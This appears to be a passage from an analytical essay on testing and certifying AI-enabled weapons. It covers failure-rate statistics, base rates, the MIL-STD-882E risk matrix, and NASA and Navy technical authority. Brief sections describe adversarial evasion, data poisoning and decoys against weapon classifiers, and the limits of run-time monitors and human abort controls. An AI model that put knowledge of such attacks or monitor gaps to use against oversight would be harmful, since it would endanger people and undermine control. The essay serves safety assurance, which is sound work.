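If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing one trial is 1 − *p*, and the chance of passing *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run of that length would have only a 5 per cent chance:

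(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the statistical rule of three, 100 trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent. A claim of less than 1 in 10,000 requires 30,000 such trials.

Safety engineers already use failure rates of this order. Safety integrity levels specify how often a protective function may fail when needed, and Khlaaf and Myers West cite them as an example of an explicit risk threshold. The rule of three shows how much failure-free testing each level would require if testing were the only evidence.

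| Safety integrity level | Failure rate must be below | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

At ten live engagements a day, 30,000 trials would take more than eight years. Software like the Bumblebee's changes within weeks, and nobody can reliably predict how retraining will change a model's performance, so the evidence would be out of date long before the trials ended.

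The test can also fail good weapons. An interceptor with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90 per cent chance, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 285,000. A single failure in 30,000 trials raises the upper bound to about 1 in 6,300, and testers would need roughly 47,000 trials in all, with no second failure, to bring the bound back down to 1 in 10,000.

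Public results from recent weapon trials fall far short of these numbers. Janes saw the Bumblebee miss a handful of times before it hit its target. If there were five misses and the attempts were independent, that result would fit any true hit rate from about 0.4 to 52 per cent. The Army may well have learned much more from the trials, but an outsider cannot work out an error rate from what Janes reported.

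The rule also depends on the trials being independent. A camera that films one lorry for 20 minutes at 25 frames a second produces 30,000 pictures, but they are closer to one trial than to 30,000, because a classifier that is right about the first frame will probably be right about most of the others. Testers who fly 300 separate sorties and record 100 pictures on each have evidence for a bound nearer to 1 per cent than to 0.01 per cent.

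The trials must also take place in the conditions in which the weapon will be used. If 29,700 trials are against open sky and 300 are against woodland, the woodland trials support a bound no tighter than 1 per cent. A unit that fights mostly over woodland should use that figure rather than the overall average.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose testers have done all this well, and they certify that a classifier detects 99 per cent of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. A track is a radar or camera record of one moving object. If a soldier at the depot gets an alarm, how likely is the object to be hostile?

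The answer depends on the base rate, which is the share of objects in the sky that are hostile. The table shows how the same classifier would label 10,000 tracks.

| Share of tracks that are hostile | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,950 | 50 | 99% |
| 10% | 990 | 90 | 92% |
| 1% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.1% | About 10 | About 100 | 9% |

Dividing the detection rate by the false alarm rate gives 99, so an alarm multiplies the odds that a track is hostile by 99. Even odds become 99 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 become even. The technical authority can certify the multiplier, but the starting odds depend on how many friendly drones are flying, whether the nearby airport is open and what the enemy is planning. Only the operational side can estimate those odds, and its estimate may be badly wrong. A commander who thinks that 1 per cent of tracks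 are hostile when the true figure is 0.1 per cent will expect half the alarms to be right, but about nine in ten will be wrong.

The effect is worse for a weapon that searches. Suppose the loitering munition from the imaginary test range kept the same error rates over a road with one launcher for every 1,000 lorries, and dived on the first thing it identified as a launcher. At the bolder setting, which detects 90 per cent of launchers and mistakes 5 per cent of lorries for launchers, it would hit a lorry about 98 times in 100. At the cautious setting, where those rates are 60 per cent and 1 per cent, it would hit a lorry about 94 times in 100.

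The Department of Defense requires test strategies to include accuracy, precision and recall, but accuracy and precision depend on the mix of objects in the test set. A precision of 99 per cent on a half-hostile test set would be badly misleading at a depot where hostile drones are rare. Calibration can fail in the same way. A score of 90 per cent that was correct on the balanced test set would mean only about an 8 per cent chance that a track is hostile where 1 per cent of tracks are. It would be safer for engineers to certify the detection and false alarm rates separately, and to give commanders a table like the one above.

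Those two rates are also averages. The false alarm rate might be near zero for birds and 20 per cent for friendly drones of a similar shape, so a base that flies many such drones should not rely on the overall figure. A second check by a different sensor can help a great deal. If a radar test were as good as the first test and independent of it, an alarm from both would raise odds of 1:99 to 99:1. Two sensors that share a blind spot, or two looks by the same camera, would raise the odds much less.

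### An enemy does not sample at random

The statistics so far cover only accidental failures. An enemy who discovers that a paint pattern makes the software mistake a launcher for a lorry will paint every launcher that way. A failure that may have occurred once in 10,000 trials because the pattern was rare can then occur every time.

No number of random trials protects against this, so testers have to attack the system on purpose. Department of Defense policy requires tests of survivability and lethality to cover several kinds of attack on AI, including evasion, which deceives the system into a wrong result, and data poisoning, which corrupts the data that developers use. Such tests can prove that a particular attack works, but a failed attack shows only that this version of the system resisted what these testers tried in the time they had.

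Afina and Mannsperger report that an attack may aim to make decision-makers hesitate by undermining their confidence in the system's output, which may not require the weapon to fail often. An enemy could do this at the depot by flying cheap decoys that resemble hostile drones. The decoys would change the mix of tracks and make each alarm less informative, even if the certified error rates for every other kind of object stayed the same.

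### Simulation, monitors and proof

Since live trials cannot supply enough evidence, engineers look for other kinds.

Simulation allows testers to run thousands of engagements overnight, including some that would be too dangerous to stage. It is good at finding failures for engineers to investigate, such as a simulated interceptor turning towards a simulated airliner. A simulated run without failures is weaker evidence, because it counts only as far as the simulation reproduces whatever the classifier responds to, and learned models can respond to details that people never notice. Testers therefore cannot simply count 29,000 simulated trials and 1,000 live ones as 30,000 live trials. To check a simulation, they usually compare simulated and live results on selected cases, particularly at the edges of the system's performance. But the Department of Defense cautions that these methods cannot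 validate a simulation for conditions where there are no live data and the system may behave in highly irregular ways.

A run-time monitor is a separate component that checks the system as it operates and intervenes when something goes wrong. One common design pairs a high-performing learned component with a simpler one that engineers know to be safe, and an overseer that switches between them. For the interceptor, the monitor might enforce a boundary two kilometres from the depot and a time limit of five minutes. Engineers can specify those limits and verify them with ordinary methods, so a certificate can prove much more about them than about target recognition. The monitor can keep the interceptor away from the airport, but it cannot determine whether a drone inside the boundary is friendly, which still depends on the classifier.

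Breaking off an attack is not always safe either, since the interceptor may let a real threat through. Human monitors can also be too slow to intervene. The ICRC notes that air defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate them. Tests of human supervision therefore need to measure reaction times when operators are overloaded, tired or bored.

Formal proof is the strongest kind of evidence where it applies. It shows mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input in a defined set, including inputs that nobody has tested. Engineers can use it on the arming logic or the two-kilometre boundary. They can also prove some things about neural networks, which are behind most modern image recognition. For example, they can prove that no change in brightness below a certain size will alter a network's output for a given picture. In 2018 a tool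 called Neurify verified safety properties of a network of 10,000 neurons, but in February 2025 the Department of Defense still regarded applying formal methods to learned models as largely a research area.

Better tools should extend such proofs to larger networks, but the harder problem for a weapon is stating what to prove. Proving that a network never labels a civilian lorry as a launcher requires somebody to define a civilian lorry in terms of pixels, so the missing specification is a problem here too. A proof also covers a mathematical version of the network, which can differ slightly from the one on the weapon because the weapon's computer uses low-precision arithmetic.

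Engineers can also try to see why a model gives its answers. A saliency map marks the parts of a picture that most influence the output. If the map for a launcher highlights the muddy track behind it, the classifier may have learned to recognise mud. Discovering this can prevent a failure, but a map that highlights the launcher itself proves little. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) compare the problem with treaty inspection. Inspectors could distinguish a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked identical by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz think research on the inner workings of AI models does not yet produce evidence that experts would accept as equally conclusive.

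| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Live trials | An upper bound on the failure rate in the conditions sampled | Rare failures and other conditions |
| Simulation | Failures worth investigating, over many scenarios | Whether clean results carry over to the real world |
| Attacks by testers | That particular countermeasures work | Whether an enemy will find others |
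| Run-time monitors | That the weapon stays within limits engineers can define | Whether it chooses the right target within them |
| Formal proof | That a precisely stated property always holds | Properties nobody can state precisely |

### Certified conditions

An honest certificate for the depot's interceptor might read something like this. Software version 4.2 made 600 independent attack runs against three types of small drone, by day, without rain, against open sky and at ranges of 200 to 1,500 metres. Friendly aircraft of two named types were present, and the interceptor attacked none of them. At 95 per cent confidence, the rate of attacks on these friendly aircraft under these conditions is below 1 in 200 runs. Testers tried two kinds of decoy and did not test the interceptor in woodland, at night or under jamming.

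A narrow certificate covers little, but a commander can use it. A broader one requires many more trials. If range, light, weather, background and type of decoy each have four settings, there are 1,024 combinations, and showing a failure rate below 1 per cent separately in each would take about 307,000 trials without a failure. Testers can reduce that number by arguing that the system behaves alike in some combinations. They would be right about many machines, but for learned software they would have to demonstrate it.

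Narrow limits on the task, area, duration and surroundings also make the outcome of using a weapon more predictable, even when the software stays the same. Better software alone cannot solve this problem. The ICRC distinguishes reliability, meaning how consistently a weapon functions as intended, from predictability, which includes knowing what will happen when somebody uses it. An anti-personnel mine can reliably explode under a certain weight, but nobody knows who will step on it. A radar-hunting munition may never malfunction and still strike a radar beside a school because its user did not know the radar was there.

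### Diluted terms and bounded evidence

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the AI industry has kept the vocabulary of safety engineering but changed its meaning, which makes it look easier than it is to decide how much confidence such limited evidence justifies. They call this "safety revisionism". A safety case used to be a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system was acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. In their account, some AI companies now use the term for broad claims about what a model will not do, such as cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without a measurable threshold. They say the meaning of red-teaming has also changed, and that in AI it now means probing a model for harmful outputs, often without reference to any particular use. They contrast this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements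 rather than certifying vehicles in general.

Khlaaf and Myers West mainly criticise general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, and some of their criticism applies less strongly to software that a manufacturer built to recognise three types of drone. Pentagon test guidance does ask for evidence tied to a particular mission. But the Department of Defense concedes that there are no well-established measures for its own ethical principles for AI, one of which is that systems be "governable". An official who certified a weapon as governable without saying what test it had passed would be doing what Khlaaf and Myers West object to. Speakers at the conference that Afina and Mannsperger describe had a related worry, that replacing established safety terms with new adjectives separates principles from the engineers who know how to test for them.

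Others argue that incomplete evidence can still justify limited use. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* (2023) accepts that testers cannot remove all risk from such weapons, and favours designs that fail without causing harm. It quotes a proposal by Wojton and colleagues to certify only some of a system's functions at first and expand its autonomy in steps, much as hospitals do with junior doctors. Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose an assurance framework for the Pentagon, built around explicit claims about a system and intended to field useful AI quickly without overlooking critical risks.

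Military practice gives this reply some support. The ICRC cites a count of 49 existing weapons that met its definition of autonomous, and says armed forces mostly confined such weapons to tasks like defending ships and bases against incoming projectiles, usually for limited periods and under human supervision. The ICRC drew a stricter conclusion, doubting that autonomous weapons could be used lawfully outside the narrowest scenarios and simplest environments.

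The two positions are closer than they look, since a traditional safety case is itself an argument for bounded use. They differ on how much evidence is enough. Three hundred trials without a failure may be adequate for an interceptor over empty fields, but not for the loitering munition over a busy road, where a 1 per cent false alarm rate could mean that most of the people killed are lorry drivers.

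Limits on use also work only if someone can tell when the weapon is outside them. Soldiers can follow an instruction to use the interceptor only by day, against open sky and within two kilometres of the depot, but not one to attack only launchers that resemble those in the test set, because they have no practical way to judge what the software would find similar. A weapon fitted with software that compares incoming pictures with the test data can warn of some differences, but testers need to check whether the warnings come in time.

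## What does an official accept when accepting the remaining risk?

Even a certificate that states its limits accurately leaves some chance that the depot's interceptor will ram the wrong aircraft, and somebody has to agree to take that risk. The US military calls this risk acceptance. The rules for it come mainly from the Department of Defense's Military Standard 882E, *System Safety* (2012). The department's directive on autonomous weapons makes this standard the basis for their safety design.

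The standard defines acceptable risk as whatever risk the appropriate official is willing to accept without further mitigation. This definition is circular as a test of safety, but it accurately describes the system, which forbids no level of risk and only requires a more senior official to accept a more serious one.

The standard's current version is Change 1 of September 2023, according to GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). Its amendments, listed in Hales's *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (2023), add wording on civilian harm but do not change the rating scheme. The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a local safety supplement, still uses the standard's risk levels.

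### How the standard rates a risk

Engineers start with a hazard, a condition that could lead to a mishap. A mishap is an event that unintentionally causes death, injury, illness, damage or loss. They then rate how bad the mishap could be:

- **Catastrophic:** a death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental harm, or a loss of $10 million or more.
- **Critical:** permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital, reversible significant environmental harm, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
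- **Marginal:** an injury or illness that costs at least one working day, reversible moderate environmental harm, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
- **Negligible:** anything less.

They also rate its probability, and a matrix combines the two ratings into a risk level. The figures in brackets come from an optional appendix.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
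| Frequent (0.1 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (0.01 to 0.1) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.001 to 0.01) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (0.000001 to 0.001) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 0.000001) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Before anyone accepts a risk, the programme should try to remove or reduce it. The best option is to design out the hazard. The next best options are, in order, design changes that make a mishap rarer or less severe, engineered safety features, warning devices, and procedures and training. For hazards that could be catastrophic or critical, the standard advises against relying on procedures and training alone. An order to use the interceptor only against open sky would therefore be a weak safeguard. Software that prevented launches over woodland would be a stronger one, if it worked.

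### Software gets a separate treatment

The standard states that the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be derived from historical data. It therefore classifies software by how much control the software has over dangerous hardware.

| Control category | What the software does | When the interceptor might fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls the hardware with no opportunity for safe intervention | Nobody can call the drone off after launch |
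| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls the hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard to act, or shows an operator information that demands immediate action | An independent abort system can stop the attack in time |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, with independent backups | A soldier confirms each attack, and backups catch faults |
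| 4. Influential | Informs operators, who need not act to avoid a mishap | The software only sorts tracks on a screen |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous hardware nor supplies safety information | The software only keeps supply records |

These names have different meanings in Directive 3000.09, which classifies weapons by who selects the target. If a soldier picks one enemy drone and launches an interceptor that nobody can recall, the weapon is semi-autonomous under the directive, but its guidance software may be in the autonomous category under the standard. If a weapon picks its own targets but an independent safeguard can stop it in time, the weapon could be autonomous under the directive while its software is semi-autonomous under the standard.

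The more control the software has, and the worse the possible mishap, the more analysis and testing the programme must do. Where a mishap could kill, software in the two categories with the most control needs analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, along with in-depth safety testing. Software in category 3 doesn't need the code analysis, and software in category 4 doesn't need the design analysis either. If a programme skips required work on the most critical software, its manager must either pay for the work or submit the software's contribution to the system's risk for acceptance as a high risk.

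These tasks suit software that people wrote line by line. A learned classifier has no written rule to inspect, so a programme's staff could complete every task and still know little about the mistake that matters most.

Another optional appendix rates software defects by counting the safeguards that remain. A defect that can lead directly to a death is a high risk. If one working interlock or human action could still prevent the death, the risk is serious; with two it is medium, and with three it is low. This method avoids guessing at probabilities, but it counts a soldier with an abort button as one safeguard whether the soldier has just come on duty or has been watching an empty screen for six hours.

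### Who signs

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering weapons, assigns each level of risk to an official:

- **High:** the acquisition executive of the military service or other component, or the acquisition executive for the whole department.
- **Serious:** an official at the level of a programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes.
- **Medium and low:** the programme manager.

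The people who accept the remaining risk are all acquisition officials. For instance, the U.S. Navy's *OPNAVINST 5100.24B* (2007) made the assistant secretary for research, development and acquisition responsible for accepting high risks. *New Defense Acquisition Memorandums Address Industrial Base Reform* reports that the Air Force's programme executive officers became "portfolio acquisition executives" in July 2026, but they still work in acquisition. The lead systems engineer, who assesses the hazards, works for the programme manager.

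A plan that gives engineers authority over the software and commanders authority over the mission therefore leaves out the officials with programme authority, who now accept the risk. An official who accepts the chance that an interceptor will ram a helicopter may also be accountable for delivering that interceptor on time. An independent technical authority could give this official better evidence, but the same official would still accept the risk unless the rules on acceptance also changed.

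There are sensible reasons for the present arrangement. A programme can pay for a redesign, whereas a commander can usually only decide whether to use the weapon. A senior acquisition official can also consider the total risk across every unit that will receive the weapon. But that official is unlikely to know how many friendly drones will fly over a particular depot next week.

A user representative speaks for the operational side and must formally concur before anyone accepts a high or serious risk. For medium and low risks, the representative still takes part, but the programme manager can accept the risk without the representative's agreement.

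The representative need not be the commander who will use the weapon. When a weapon enters service, the representative is a command or agency formally designated to speak for its users in the requirements process, through which the military decides what equipment it needs. For tests, it is the command responsible for the people exposed to the risk. A brigade that lends soldiers for a trial may therefore have a more direct say in the risk than the officer who later uses the finished weapon to defend a depot. The representative must also be a peer of the official who accepts the risk, so for a high risk the representative must be very senior.

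It has also become less clear who this person is. The standard's definition relies on the old requirements process, the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System. The Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) ordered a major reform of that system. *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)*, a briefing on the replacement that took effect in January 2026, describes the old system as disestablished. The services can presumably carry over their existing designations, but the definition now refers to a defunct process. Even before the reform, the U.S. Air Force's *AFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AFLCMCSUP* (2023) gave staff a contact for when they were unsure who should decide on a risk.

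### The same interceptor at two depots

Suppose that the interceptor wrongly attacks 1 in 10,000 of the non-hostile tracks that it observes. One depot is near a busy airfield and has 5,000 such tracks a month. Another is in empty country and has 50. The expected number of wrong engagements is the error rate multiplied by the number of non-hostile tracks:

- busy depot: 0.0001 × 5,000 = 0.5 a month, or one every two months;
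- quiet depot: 0.0001 × 50 = 0.005 a month, or one in almost 17 years.

If some of the tracks are crewed aircraft, a wrong engagement could kill somebody, so the severity is catastrophic. The appendix's figures then give these ratings:

| How the programme counts | Expected mishaps | Probability level | Risk level | Who accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per month, busy depot | 0.5 | Frequent | High | Acquisition executive |
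| Per month, quiet depot | 0.005 | Occasional | High | Acquisition executive |
| Per non-hostile track, either depot | 0.0001 | Remote | Serious | Programme executive officer level |

The monthly risk is a hundred times greater at the busy depot, but both depots get the same risk level and need the same signature. Counting mishaps per track lowers the rating without making anybody safer. The standard lets programmes count mishaps per missile firing, flight hour, year of service or another measure of exposure, and requires them only to document the numerical definitions they use. An official who sees "serious" on the form should therefore ask which measure of exposure the programme used.

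The risk level depends just as much on severity. If every non-hostile track were an uncrewed drone worth less than $100,000, and falling wreckage could not hurt anyone, the monthly risk would be medium at the busy depot and low at the quiet one. The programme manager could accept both without the users' concurrence, even though the busy unit would lose a friendly drone about every two months.

It would be hard to bring the busy depot's risk down to serious by improving the software. The error rate would have to fall below 1 in 5 million tracks, and by the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 15 million trials without an error. The commander could reduce the risk much more easily by having the unit switch the interceptor on only during raids, for about seven hours a month. If other traffic were spread evenly, the interceptor would then observe about 50 non-hostile tracks, and the expected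 number of wrong engagements would fall to 0.005.

That is a procedure, the kind of remedy the standard ranks last. One of the standard's stated aims is to manage hazards through engineering "rather than addressing hazards as operational considerations". This makes sense for a faulty fuse, which is dangerous wherever soldiers carry it. It fits target recognition less well, because much of the danger depends on what else is in the sky. Only the operational side can control that exposure, though engineers can estimate the error rate.

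A hundred quiet depots would together average 0.5 wrong engagements a month, as many as the busy one. Each depot's commander could reasonably regard an accident as very unlikely, but the acquisition executive who approved the weapon for all of them should expect about six a year.

### What the rating leaves out

The example assumes a known error rate. If testing could show only that the rate was below 1 in 200 tracks, the quiet depot might see as many as 0.25 wrong engagements a month, 50 times the earlier figure. Under the standard, assessors who lack suitable numbers choose among verbal descriptions such as "unlikely, but possible to occur in the life of an item". The standard has no category for an unknown probability, so a guess and a careful measurement can get the same code. Officials would be better informed if the form showed the upper bound as well as the best estimate.

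The scheme does not cover intended harm, because a mishap must be unintentional. It is a mishap if the loitering munition mistakes a lorry for a launcher. If a commander attacks a real launcher knowing that the blast will probably kill people nearby, their deaths are an expected result of the attack and are governed by the law on attacks. Some harm from autonomous weapons does not fit clearly into either case. The commander of the busy depot does not intend any particular wrong engagement but can foresee about six a year, and they may happen while the software performs exactly as certified. The matrix can rate these engagements, but "mishap" is a misleading word for them, because the official has accepted them in advance, knowing roughly how many to expect.

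The 2012 text of the standard already told engineers to consider the public. According to Hales, Change 1 added a commitment to mitigate civilian harm, a definition of the term, and civilian harm requirements as an example of what programmes should identify. The Pentagon's plan on civilian harm had more specifically ordered safety reviews to cover features such as making a weapon safe, aborting it after launch and adjusting its explosive power. None of these three features appears in the amendments that Hales lists.

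DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, explain that the wider policy also considers damage to essential services such as clean water and electricity. The severity scale has no good way to measure this. If wreckage knocked out a town's water pump, assessors would rate the damage by the price of the pump unless they traced the illness that followed. The scale also gives one death the same severity as 40. The users' representative can refuse a risk on behalf of the soldiers who operate the weapon, but the procedure assigns nobody to refuse it on behalf of people who live under its flight path.

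A revision may deal with some of these problems. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that a technical group had identified 62 gaps in the standard and that the Air Force would prepare a new edition if the department approved one.

The matrix also omits the risk of not having the weapon. Suppose one hostile drone a month attacks each depot, and the interceptor raises the chance of stopping it from 50 to 90 per cent. It would then prevent 0.4 hits a month at each depot. At the quiet depot that is 80 times the number of wrong engagements, so the case for using it is strong. At the busy depot, which the matrix also rates as high risk, the interceptor would cause 0.5 wrong engagements a month to prevent 0.4 hits, so the unit would be better off without it unless a hit did much more damage than a wrong engagement.

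Hegseth's counter-drone guidance requires officials to record the "risk of inaction", which could cause the opposite problem. Officials are right to count the harm from delay, but a claim that a weapon will prevent 0.4 hits a month needs as much evidence as a claim about its error rate.

### What a commander needs to know

A commander learns more from hearing that the interceptor will probably attack a friendly or civilian aircraft about once every two months than from hearing only that the risk is "high". In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) of CNA, the US Navy's federally funded research centre, tried to collect everything that officials should ask before handing decisions to an autonomous system. They extracted 4,641 concerns from almost 200 documents, some by opponents of autonomous weapons, and reduced them to 565 questions under 13 headings.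 Programme offices can turn the questions into contract requirements, and commanders can use them as a checklist before an operation.

Several headings cover what the matrix misses: whether autonomy brings a military advantage that justifies the added risk, whether the tests represented the intended surroundings, whether people can deactivate a system that misbehaves, and whether a mission will last so long or range so far that the earlier risk assessment no longer holds. Using the same questions for purchase and for operations lets a commander check whether current conditions match those the engineers had in mind.

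The list is still too long for an officer with an hour to decide. Most of the questions take a yes or no answer, so they can reveal a danger but not how often it will cause harm. Stumborg and colleagues declined to rank the questions because the importance of each depends on the mission. They pointed out that only two of their documents mentioned recognising an act of surrender, though this clearly matters in many situations. Somebody therefore has to pick the relevant questions in advance for each weapon and type of mission.

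For the depot's interceptor, a usable summary could fit on one page:

| What the commander needs | Example | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated limits | Version 4.2, by day, without rain, against open sky | Testers |
| Error rates by condition | An upper bound for each type of friendly aircraft | Testers |
| Untested cases | Woodland, night and jamming | Testers |
| Expected exposure | Friendly and civilian flights during the hours of use | The commander's staff |
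| The cost of going without | Likely attacks, and how well other defences would stop them | The commander's staff |
| A way to stop the system | The abort procedure and the last moment at which it works | Engineers and operators |
| An expiry date | The next software update or 60 days, whichever comes first | Whoever issues the certificate |

The entry on stopping the system needs to include the time available as well as the procedure. If the interceptor closes at 50 metres a second and begins its final attack from 400 metres away, a soldier has eight seconds to notice a mistake, decide to abort and press the button. If the abort signal travels by radio, the commander also needs to know whether it will get through enemy jamming.

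An expiry date would add a safeguard that the standard lacks, because permission to use the weapon would lapse unless somebody looked at the evidence again and renewed it. The standard can already tie an acceptance to a particular hardware and software configuration, and officials must accept a risk again if they discover that it is higher than they thought. But if the enemy switches to a drone that looks like a friendly one, or a nearby airfield reopens, the old acceptance remains in force until somebody notices that it no longer fits the circumstances.

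## Has independent technical authority made dangerous systems safer?

Officials who accept the risk of a weapon rely on engineers to tell them how large that risk is. After fatal accidents, the US Navy, NASA and the British armed forces each tried to protect these engineers from managers who needed a favourable answer. The Navy's submarine safety record since then is excellent, but the results elsewhere are harder to interpret. It is hard to tell how much independence contributed to safety, because accidents were already rare and each organisation made many other changes at the same time.

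### The Navy's warrant holders

SECNAVINST 5400.15, an instruction issued by the US Secretary of the Navy, defines technical authority as the "authority, responsibility, and accountability to establish, monitor, and approve technical standards, tools, and processes". Lind (2019) quotes this definition in *Engineering and Technical Authority Overview*, a briefing from the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which engineers, buys and maintains the Navy's ships.

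The Navy gives this authority to named experts, called technical warrant holders, who each cover one technical area, such as welding and non-ferrous metals in ships' structures. When a post becomes vacant, a deputy of NAVSEA's chief engineer picks a candidate, who completes a self-appraisal and goes before a review board. Only the chief engineer can appoint a warrant holder. Warrant holders set the standards in their area, and if a product falls short of a standard, they judge the risk and decide whether to allow an exception. They do not answer to programme authority for these judgements.

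Technical authorities are less independent than this sounds. Seime conceded in a briefing that the programme manager controls the money and so has the final say. Lind notes that technical authorities do their work on standards "as resourced by Programmatic Authority", so a programme that dislikes a standard can decline to pay for a better one. Warrant holders who manage ship design are accountable to both the technical and the programme chains of command, and those who integrate warfare systems hold a second post in the programme offices. According to Burchett (2022), in *NAVSEA Technical Authority and the CAD/PAD Technical Warrant Holder*, the official who signs the certificate may come from either the technical or the programme side, depending on the procedure that the responsible technical authority has written.

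The U.S. Navy is now dismantling part of this model. In March 2026 it created five more portfolio acquisition executives, who each run a group of weapon programmes. *Navy unveils acquisition reform, establishes five more PAE organizations* (Breaking Defense, 2026) quotes Jason Potter, the Navy's acting acquisition chief, as saying that these executives receive "most technical authority", which systems commands such as NAVSEA used to hold. Potter said the aim was to let them make decisions without checking with other senior officers. The Navy expects about 70 per cent of technical, contracting and sustainment functions, and the staff who perform them, to move to the executives.

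The first of them, the executive for robotics and autonomous systems, has existed since December 2025. Many of the engineers who judge the Navy's autonomous weapons may therefore come to work for the official who has to deliver those weapons. The Navy's argument for the change is reasonable. Vice Admiral Seiko Okano told Breaking Defense that programme managers had controlled very few of the factors that decided whether a programme succeeded, and that accountability was fractured. But Okano also said that success would be measured primarily by speed of delivery, and technical authority was supposed to resist the pressure to deliver quickly.

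Congress has forbidden this kind of merger in the U.S. Coast Guard. A Coast Guard instruction quotes a 2010 law that lets the commandant designate someone else to hold technical authority, but forbids delegating it to the chief acquisition officer.

### Columbia and NASA's technical authorities

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning from orbit on 1 February 2003, killing seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

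The Shuttle Program controlled its own schedule, costs, safety, technical requirements and waivers. A waiver allowed the shuttle to fly with a part that did not meet a requirement. The programme listed 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and 3,233 of them, about three-quarters, had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

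The same arrangement affected decisions during the flight. Engineers assessing the foam strike asked for pictures of the wing in orbit. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the wing was in danger without the images that could have shown it. Their computer model could not replace the images, because the foam was 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. In weapon-testing terms, they were using the model far outside its certified conditions. The safety staff in the meetings were largely silent.

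Repeated reforms had failed to make NASA's safety oversight independent. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, Congress made NASA set up separate safety offices, but their funding was tied to the programmes they oversaw. The commission on the 1986 Challenger accident asked for an independent headquarters office with direct authority over safety. NASA created the office without that authority, and safety staff across the agency still depended on programmes and field centres for funding. Congress's auditors concluded in 1990 that NASA still had no independent and effective safety organisation, and an outside task force reached much the same conclusion in 2002.

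The board therefore recommended a new engineering authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body able to waive them. It would also run the hazard reporting system, decide what counted as an anomaly, and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, in a report by Warwick.

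NASA began by copying the Navy. Its chief engineer appointed warrant holders, paid them from a headquarters fund, and gave them equal standing with programme managers on human safety. Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) reported that, as the warrant holders were reviewing the first shuttle flight after the accident, a shuttle manager praised their "serious independent engineering evaluation", while others complained privately about how long it took.

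The scheme did not last long. In 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, moved the authority from individual warrant holders to the engineering departments of NASA's field centres. This was a retreat from the idea of a separate body, but a department has the staff and laboratories to do its own analysis, and a lone expert may not. Griffin also divided certification before a flight into three parts. The technical authority certified that the requirements, if met, would support safe operation. The programme manager certified that the programme had met them, and the safety organisation certified that the manager had complied.

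That division would suit weapon algorithms better than a single certificate, because it distinguishes an inadequate standard from a failure to meet the standard. If the depot's interceptor passed every test against open sky and then rammed a friendly drone over woodland, the fault would lie with whoever certified the standard as sufficient.

Under the rule on waivers, which NASA kept, technical authorities approve any change to their own requirements. NASA (2013) sums this up as "projects don't check their own work". NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* adds that each holder's authority must be traceable to the administrator and that funding must not come from a programme.

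A technical authority who loses an argument can appeal to a higher level. Before the shuttle flight STS-121 in 2006, programme managers decided to launch, and the institutional side appealed because foam might come off another part of the fuel tank. The appeal reached the administrator, Griffin, who chose to launch, and the shuttle came home safely. NASA's *From the Administrator* (2013) presents the appeal as the system working well, since a decision of that size deserved attention at the top. The objectors could take the decision to the administrator but could not stop the launch, so their authority was closer to concurrence than to a veto. The safe landing does not prove them wrong, since a flight with a 1 in 20 chance of disaster would also usually land safely.

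NASA's programme management rules, NPR 7120.5, also divide responsibility for accepting risk. The technical authority must concur on the technical merits, and the responsible manager must formally accept the risk. If people could die, those at risk, or their representative, must also consent. An astronaut can refuse to fly, but it is hard to see how civilians under an interceptor's flight path could have the same right in a war.

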